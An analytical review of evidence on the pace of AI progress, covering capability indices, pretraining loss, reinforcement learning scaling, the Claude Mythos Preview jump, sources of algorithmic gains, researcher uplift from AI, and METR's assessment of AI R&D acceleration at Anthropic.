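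The choice of benchmarks can change an estimated trend even when it barely affects how models rank. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used a similar ability scale to estimate how fast the price of AI of a given quality was falling, then removed the benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into training data. The ranking of models stayed almost identical, with a correlation of 0.998, but the estimated rate of price decline shifted by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a headline figure of 0.73.

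A change in the tests can create a sharp break in the index at the same date, which smoothly stretching the whole scale can't do. Around 2024, benchmark designers produced many new tests in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. The mix of tests behind the index shifted towards those skills just as models began to improve at them.

The newer tests also have higher discrimination, about one and a half times that of older ones on average. The formula includes a term for discrimination, but the fitting procedure keeps the values for different tests closer together than the raw data suggest, to avoid extreme estimates. Some of the steep rise in scores on the new tests may therefore be counted as gains in the models' abilities rather than as higher discrimination.

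METR's time horizons might contain a similar distortion, because the suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the best models moved from one to the other at about the same time. The mathematics index shares some of its benchmarks with the ECI. The simultaneous breaks in these three measures are therefore weaker evidence of a speed-up than breaks in three independent measures would be. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, shows no break, and it is the only one that comes from a single benchmark with a single format.

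However, a change in the tests can't easily explain the gap between models released at the same time. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7 on the ECI, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model at that point, scored 135.2. Even GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model released in February 2025, reached only 137.6. The step up in 2024 is therefore well supported, at least for the skills in the tests. Changes in the benchmarks could more easily have affected the steeper slope since then, because it is based on models released up to two years apart.

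### Measuring progress by how well models predict text

How well a model predicts text after pretraining is itself a measure of progress. For each fragment of text, the developer takes the probability the model gave to the correct fragment and calculates its negative natural logarithm. The average over a large body of text is the model's loss, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

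*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for measuring AI progress by a model's loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text it wasn't trained on. The text stays the same from year to year, so nobody has to write harder questions as models improve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI's abilities come mainly from training models to predict better, and that later training mostly makes use of what is already there. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same held-out text from the company's own code. A Chinese news report, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models began solving one long-standing open problem in mathematics after another when the loss reached about 0.76.

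These figures show a much sharper break than the ECI does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents the data as evidence against the common belief that pretraining had stopped producing gains.

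On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve and several objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Its main weakness is that it leaves out all gains from reinforcement learning. The examples in the table come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), and their capability scores come from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

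| Model | Loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss alone would not have revealed the 2024 speed-up in capability. From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140.

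Kaplan also objects to OpenAI's proposal to use loss as a basis for limits on AI development, because a company could change the figure by adjusting its training data or the format of the evaluation. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain ability. Loss is difficult to compare between companies because each measures it on its own code, which makes the slopes comparable but not the levels.

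The measures also diverge in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but the ECI stayed on its trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text while working on an answer. A model could then predict text much better than an older one without having an equally large lead on tests that allow long reasoning.

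The faster fall in the loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then applied all the research from that period at once. At the rate before February 2026, the loss would have taken about five years to fall as far as it did in the next nine months. Two years of accumulated research can explain that only if the failed attempts had also slowed the earlier decline, as gw believes. If gw is right, the decline should soon slow.

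Unlike the ECI, loss has a natural unit, but it isn't a unit of ability. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how low the loss can go, since some of what people write is unpredictable. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in prediction could bring a large gain in ability, so ability could be accelerating even if loss falls steadily.

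## Do the jumps come from a few breakthroughs or from many small gains?

A few large ideas account for much of the measured progress in AI, but most of their benefit arrived gradually, as companies applied them with more compute. Many smaller improvements, especially in training data, account for much of the rest. Two recent jumps stand out. The first came in late 2024 with reasoning models, after which the best models improved almost twice as fast as before. The second came in April 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

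### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI's o1 went through far more RL than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o. It also writes out its reasoning before it answers and uses much more computation on each answer. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* emphasizes that the improvement didn't require much more training compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the change improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, though reasoning models cost much more to run.

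These changes are hard to separate because one leads to another. RL rewards a model for correct answers, and the model gets more of them by reasoning for longer, which takes more computation. o1's higher scores could mean that it reasons better, or just that it reasons for longer.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford uses OpenAI's benchmark results to compare the gains from more reinforcement learning (RL) with the gains from more computation per answer. He finds that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from a 100-fold increase in computation per answer. A tenfold increase in RL compute is therefore worth only about a threefold increase in computation per answer. The two effects aren't fully separate, though, because RL taught the models to make good use of the extra computation.

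### Was the speed-up temporary?

One explanation of the 2024 break implies that it can't last. RL began as a small part of training costs, so companies could increase it very quickly without spending much more. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, OpenAI used ten times as much reasoning training for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier.

If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, multiplying RL by ten raises the total only from 101 to 110. The next tenfold increase raises it to 200, and the one after that to 1,100. Once RL is a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year.

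Scores in mathematics and coding seem to rise roughly with the logarithm of RL compute, so each tenfold increase brings a similar gain. Growing RL compute tenfold every four months gives three such gains a year, while growing it fourfold a year gives 0.6 of one. If nothing else changed, slowing from the first rate to the second would cut the yearly gain from scaling RL by four-fifths. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that the slowdown could begin within about a year. Ord also expects RL scale-ups to become impractical soon, after which most further gains from this approach would require longer reasoning and therefore more expensive answers.

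Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* reports an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek spent only about $1 million on the RL phase of its R1 model, while leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Partly because RL spending started so low, the analyst Ege Erdil predicted that AI progress would accelerate in 2025, and METR's time horizons did grow faster that year.

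The predicted slowdown is not visible in the 2026 data. Epoch AI's capability index kept rising at its faster rate until at least the summer, and in November METR's time horizon was still doubling in under four months. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a page of benchmark results, lists a score of 160 for an OpenAI model from 5 March and 173 for the best model it tracks. That 13-point gain took at most nine months, in which the existing trend would have added about 10.5 points. The difference is within the uncertainty of individual scores, but a slowdown would have made the gain smaller than the trend.

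The limit on RL may be real but not yet have taken effect, which is hard to rule out because frontier developers disclose little about how much RL they do. Pretraining may also have become the main source of gains, since OpenAI's models began to predict text much better in early 2026, just when RL should have been getting hard to scale further. Epoch AI raised a third possibility at the time, that better training problems and methods mattered more than growth in RL compute, which was the input the scaling argument focused on.

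Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. If time horizons doubled every 3.5 months for two years and then went back to doubling every seven months, AI would reach every later milestone two years earlier than without the speed-up.

### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On AECI, the company's internal capability index, its successive best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 lie close to a line that rises 13.6 points a year. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a report on that model's abilities and risks, Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the line. That is about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years).

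*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a higher number, partly because it counts all the progress since Opus 4.6 instead of only the progress above the old trend line. In the two months between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the old line would have risen by 2.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8.1 points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that would have taken about seven months at the old rate.

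The rest of the difference comes from how Anthropic tests for acceleration. It fits one straight line to its models before a chosen release and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope goes from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it goes from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. Multiplying 4.28 by two months gives the 8.6 months the title is based on.

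That second slope depends on one new model and a gap of two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about a third lower. The article estimates a gain of about eight points from Anthropic's chart, or roughly six months of progress. Six or seven months of progress in two months is therefore a better estimate than eight or more, though all of these figures are uncertain. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to place the model precisely, and that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed the score.

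Anthropic writes that the gains it could identify "are confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". Its staff interviewed the people who made the advances, who said they had done so without significant help from AI. The company gave some details to external reviewers but published none, so outsiders can't tell whether the gains came from one breakthrough or several smaller improvements.

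A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained a much larger model. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Of four possible explanations, Todd favours two, a fluke and an unusually large increase in training compute. Anthropic couldn't repeat such an increase every two months, so progress would soon slow again. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that training took about 10²⁷ calculations. That roughly matches the industry's long-run trend, so the increase may have been unusual only for Anthropic.

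Anthropic's statement doesn't rule this out, because it contrasts human research with help from AI, not with compute. Human research and compute could both have contributed. A research advance may have made such a large training run worthwhile.

The next models somewhat support the compute explanation. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the normal error. If the jump had come from a new method that needed little compute and worked on models of any size, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless the method came too late for its training. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes the result as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its size. But in May, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.8 between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, so smaller models closed part of the gap within weeks.

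There may have been hardly any jump for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's earlier models had been behind OpenAI's on Epoch AI's public index, where Opus 4.6 scores 156. Todd reports that outsiders converted Mythos Preview's AECI score to about 161 on the public scale, close to the industry's existing trend. But the model was unusual in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen tests, mostly of how well models build working attacks, and puts Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend.

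### Which ideas produced the progress?

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by taking the growth in capability and subtracting the part that extra training compute would explain. In 2024, Ho and colleagues applied this approach to hundreds of language models and estimated that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Because this figure combines all the gains that compute doesn't explain, it doesn't show which inventions were responsible or whether there were few or many.

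Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, undid one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference. All the improvements together, including the change from an older type of network, gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the researchers could explain less than a 100-fold gain at this small scale.

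Most of the missing gain seems to depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM, a standard design for language before 2017, reads text one fragment at a time. The transformer, which replaced it, can compare all the fragments with one another at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach the weaker of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the stronger one. The researchers then extended these trends to the scale of 2023 models.

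| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 72 percent |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16 percent |
| All other improvements they included | 2.6 times | 12 percent |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply, to a total of about 3,360. The better balance between model size and training text comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule, under which developers increase the number of parameters and the amount of text in equal proportion. Under an earlier rule, they built models that were too large for their training text.

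These results explain how a few ideas can produce a smooth curve. The transformer appeared in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing because the compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year. A company that trained the same transformer design on more compute every year would seem to improve its algorithms by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

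The standard formula for effective compute therefore wrongly treats better methods and more compute as separate sources of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts this criticism and considers an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until a company has enough compute to use it. Small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than large ones have. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold in a decade at the smallest scales, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would give for hardware.

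The exact shares are uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend on extending the curves across about five orders of magnitude. Few people have studied how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap between them and transformers. The two main changes still accounted for most of the gain when the researchers varied the difference between the curves by 25 percent. But the study's total gain is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and its coverage ends in 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models.

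Agreement between published estimates doesn't settle the question either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three well-known estimates that all imply that costs halve every six to eight months. Two are for training and the third is for running a finished model, so their agreement is a coincidence.

### Better data

Gundlach and colleagues did not test different training data, which may account for much of the missing gain. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with the newer Qwen3, whose training included vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions. Llama 2 may well be better at recalling old, obscure forum posts, but tests don't measure that.

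*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports the best experiment on this question. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data improved results as much as using 12 times the compute would have, while replacing the recipe was equivalent to using 3.7 times the compute.

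The 12-fold gain from data came from a series of modest improvements, such as collecting text from more of the web and training a program to pick out the most useful pages. As in the earlier study, the gains from the recipe and the data overlapped. Using the best of both improved efficiency by 57 percent a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold.

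The two studies cover different periods and inputs, which is why Patel and Han's result seems to contradict the finding that two changes in design and scaling produced most of the progress. Patel and Han start in 2019, when the transformer was already standard, and Gundlach and colleagues leave data out. Both find that the many adjustments to the transformer since 2019 have brought a modest gain in efficiency, less than tenfold in total. Taken together, the studies show that progress came from one very large idea (the transformer), a useful correction to how companies scaled it up, and steady work on data.

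Tests on small models may overstate the importance of better data, because small models have little room to store poor text. Patel and Han also argue that many design changes were valuable mainly because they kept larger training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Efficiency tests on small models can't detect that benefit. But Epoch AI notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than design changes that help only at large scale.

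### How often does technology jump?

Other areas of computing have mostly advanced in small steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. She found that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and that the improvements were usually fairly smooth over several years.

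AI Impacts (2019), a research group, later looked at technology more broadly and collected about ninety suggestions of inventions that might have caused a sudden jump. For 38 trends, its researchers extended past progress as a straight line or an exponential curve, then measured how many years ahead of that projection each new record was. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that ten events clearly produced more than a century of progress at once. For example, the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, while a thousand years of earlier work on explosives had raised power relative to TNT only from about 0.5 to 2.

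On average, these large jumps made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends in the collection had a large jump. Chess programs improved so evenly that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current AI boom, was only a few years ahead of a short trend.

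By this standard, neither of the recent AI jumps is remarkable. The project counted only jumps of at least ten years. Reasoning models were about nine months ahead of the old trend when they appeared, and Mythos Preview was about five months ahead. But AI has been improving much faster than most of the technologies in the study, so what models can do can change a lot in a few months.

Some jumps in the study came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far. When one crossed it in 1919, it travelled about four times as fast as the best ocean liners. AI may produce similar jumps, since a model that can complete nine-tenths of a job may be of little use until it can do the rest.

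Grace also noticed that jumps often come with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, after the first big jump in high-temperature superconductors, researchers quickly found several better ones. The 2024 break in AI, with its step up and steeper slope, fits that pattern. Grace describes the link as a quick observation that needs checking, and some jumps weren't followed by faster progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship when it was launched in the 1850s, and by many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years.

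## How much faster do researchers work with AI?

Researchers at the leading AI companies probably get 1.5 to 3 times as much done with AI as without it, a factor called their uplift. This range is a rough judgement, because nobody has reliably compared the same researchers with and without the current models. Anthropic credited the advances behind Claude Mythos Preview to people, but AI can still speed those people up by doing other parts of their work.

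Self-reports give some of the highest estimates and are the least reliable. Counts of code are more objective, but it is hard to work out from them how much faster research gets done. Randomised trials are the best evidence, but they have become difficult to run because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

### What researchers report

Anthropic's staff have reported more uplift as the models have improved. In Anthropic's 2025 survey, employees said they used Claude in 60 percent of their work and were 50 percent more productive, an uplift of 1.5. Heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, but the forum writer wunan suspects these figures are inflated. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as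 without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

These surveys don't form a clean trend because they used different questions with different groups of people, and some had fewer than 20 respondents. METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report and criticised its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

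A deeper problem is that people tend to report how much faster they do a task, even if the task matters little. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but would never have spent a week on it. Between February and April, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both their speed and the value of their work to themselves, their team or their leadership. The median reported uplift was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question's wording. Anthropic's poll partly avoided this by asking about projects that people would have worked on anyway.

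METR's staff reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly developers in an earlier METR study had misjudged AI's effect on their speed. In that randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

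The trial used models that are now long out of date, so it is weak evidence about uplift today, but it is still useful as a check on self-reports. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated in March 2026 by the same proportion as the trial's participants, their fourfold uplift would have been a little under threefold. That proportion may have changed, especially among people with much more experience of AI.

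### What eight times as much code is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Merging means adding a finished change to the company's shared code. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. Neither figure depends on anyone's memory. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

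Even if all the code were equally good, researchers also have to choose experiments, interpret results and talk to one another. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster:

uplift = 1 / ((1 − β) + β / g)

Here β is the share of working time spent on coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, and coding is now eight times faster. The same work now takes 20 + 2.5 = 22.5 hours, so the uplift is 40 / 22.5, or about 1.8. If coding took no time at all, the uplift would still be only 2. Anthropic has already reached this kind of limit, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it.

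Thomas Kwa, the METR researcher who was first author of the original time-horizon study, calculates a larger overall speedup from the same figure of eight. The example above has people coding eight times as fast, while Kwa's calculation has them producing eight times as much code. Amdahl's law assumes that research always needs coding and other work in the same proportions. If it did, the amount of code would rise only as much as everything else and could never more than double. An eightfold increase therefore means either that researchers have changed the mix of their work or that much of the new code isn't equivalent to the old.

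Kwa starts from the first possibility. In the simplest version, known to economists as a Cobb-Douglas function, research output is:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

If β is one half and researchers produce eight times as much code but do the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 2.83, the square root of eight. Each addition of code raises output by less than the one before, but extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, a researcher might run ten small experiments instead of thinking for days about which one to run.

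Kwa then varied how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 under Amdahl's law and 1 in the Cobb-Douglas version. The table shows what each value would imply if code output rose eightfold.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5 percent | 2.56 |
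| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95 percent | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes because the two unknowns offset each other. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will spend less time on it, so they must have become extremely fast at coding to produce eight times as much code, which frees many hours for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend most of their time on it, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

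The result is more sensitive to β, which Kwa sets at one half because most people asked found that reasonable. If coding were only a third of the job, the Cobb-Douglas formula would give an uplift of 2. Kwa also assumes that researchers divide their time to benefit research most, and that AI gives no help outside coding. The second assumption makes the estimate too low. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.

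The most questionable assumption is that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes a middle value of 1.83, which reduces the eightfold increase to a 4.4-fold one. A more detailed version of the model, in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, then gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1, compared with 2.3 to 2.7 without the correction for length.

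Wordy code is unlikely to explain most of the increase, though. Output per person at Anthropic was already 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it then more than tripled by the second quarter of 2026. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

Others at METR disagree. In a comment that Kwa published with the calculation, Nate Rush accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but objects to drawing so much from a single measure. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than to eight times. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of only about 1.6.

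The disagreement is mostly about how much of the extra code helps research, and some evidence supports Rush's side. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic's staff said 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic had never considered them worth four years of anyone's time. The count also includes anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so part of the rise may come from people who build products. Kwa thinks better internal data from Anthropic could at least partly resolve the question.

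Newer models have made little visible difference to how many changes developers finish, a measure less prone to padding than lines of code. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) studied a US export-control directive that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who had never used the model. The share of proposed changes that projects accepted within a week was only 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95 percent interval −1.4 to +4.3).

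Hua also studied upgrades between other Claude models. Developers who switched to a newer model finished 2.4 percent more changes a week than those who didn't (interval −4.9 to +10.2 percent). This is good evidence against a large, immediate jump in the number of finished changes, but weaker evidence about their value, because a one-line fix counts as much as a major feature. The acceptance rate had little room to rise because it was already above 90 percent and developers had approved nearly all the changes themselves.

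### How much AI helps with the rest of the job

If coding is only half of research, further speedup depends increasingly on the other half. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leadership, to full autonomy. The figures below come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

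| Level of automation, August 2026 | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|
| AI works with no human involvement | None |
| AI leads | About 26 percent |
| AI collaborates or does more | Over 90 percent |

In February, AI had led less than 1 percent of the work. To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. Anthropic's own model, Claude, then examined how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Any bias in that model's grading would affect the results.

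The index can't be converted directly into uplift, because it measures who does the work, not how much time people save. Suppose the tasks that AI leads used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none. By Amdahl's law, that alone would give an uplift of only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The true figure could be much higher, since AI also saves time on tasks where it collaborates, or somewhat lower, since people still have to supervise the tasks it leads.

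Supervising AI takes a growing amount of time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Employees tracked over time produced more as they adopted new tools. But even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and the researchers conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can achieve.

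AI is improving at research judgement, though the evidence is limited. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, rated the model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 percent for Mythos Preview. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's choice was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. AI may save researchers some wasted effort, but these results don't show that it can replace a good researcher's judgement.

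### Why trials have become harder

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include no effect, but the returning developers' result differs markedly from that of the first trial, in which tasks took 19 percent longer with AI.

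The models had improved, and more developers were using agents that could carry out a whole task. Developers had also become less willing to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial because they would have to do half their tasks that way, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The trial was therefore missing many of the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

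Agents also made time harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while waiting for them. METR concluded that its estimates were probably too low and that the trial's design no longer worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless states that newer models speed developers up materially. That is a reasonable reading of the results and of what developers told METR, but the trial can't establish the size of the speedup.

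One way around the problem is to compare two AI models, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR did this in a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026). Participants were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program fine-tunes a model, which means training an already trained model further. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

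That figure is the speedup from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, which was released about four months earlier, not the speedup from using AI instead of no AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people twice as fast at this task as they were without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast. The total would be 1.8 times if Opus 4.6 gave no help.

The pilot's task also suits AI unusually well, because a computer can time every attempt. In a similar test, Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. AI probably speeds up research less when the goal is vague or each experiment takes days.

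## Has AI doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic?

Anthropic's models have probably improved 1.4 to 2 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, at least on tasks with clear goals. AI has very likely contributed, but the estimate that it caused most of the speed-up is based on evidence that isn't public. Both points come mainly from an assessment by METR, which spent eleven weeks inside the company in 2026. Trials and surveys measure how much more one researcher gets done with AI, whereas METR tried to find out whether the whole company was producing better models sooner.

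### Eleven weeks inside the company

While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, it invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The review ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

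METR held about fifteen interviews and studied data on training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models. For those models, METR relied largely on the company's own measurements.

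METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly to analyse the data. Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), lists two other possible influences that METR disclosed. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to AI companies.

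METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, which would mean that a year of work now produces as much progress as about sixteen months or three years did at the old pace.

### The AECI trend since October 2025

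The most important published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The new rate is about 29 points a year, nearly as much as Anthropic previously gained in two years.

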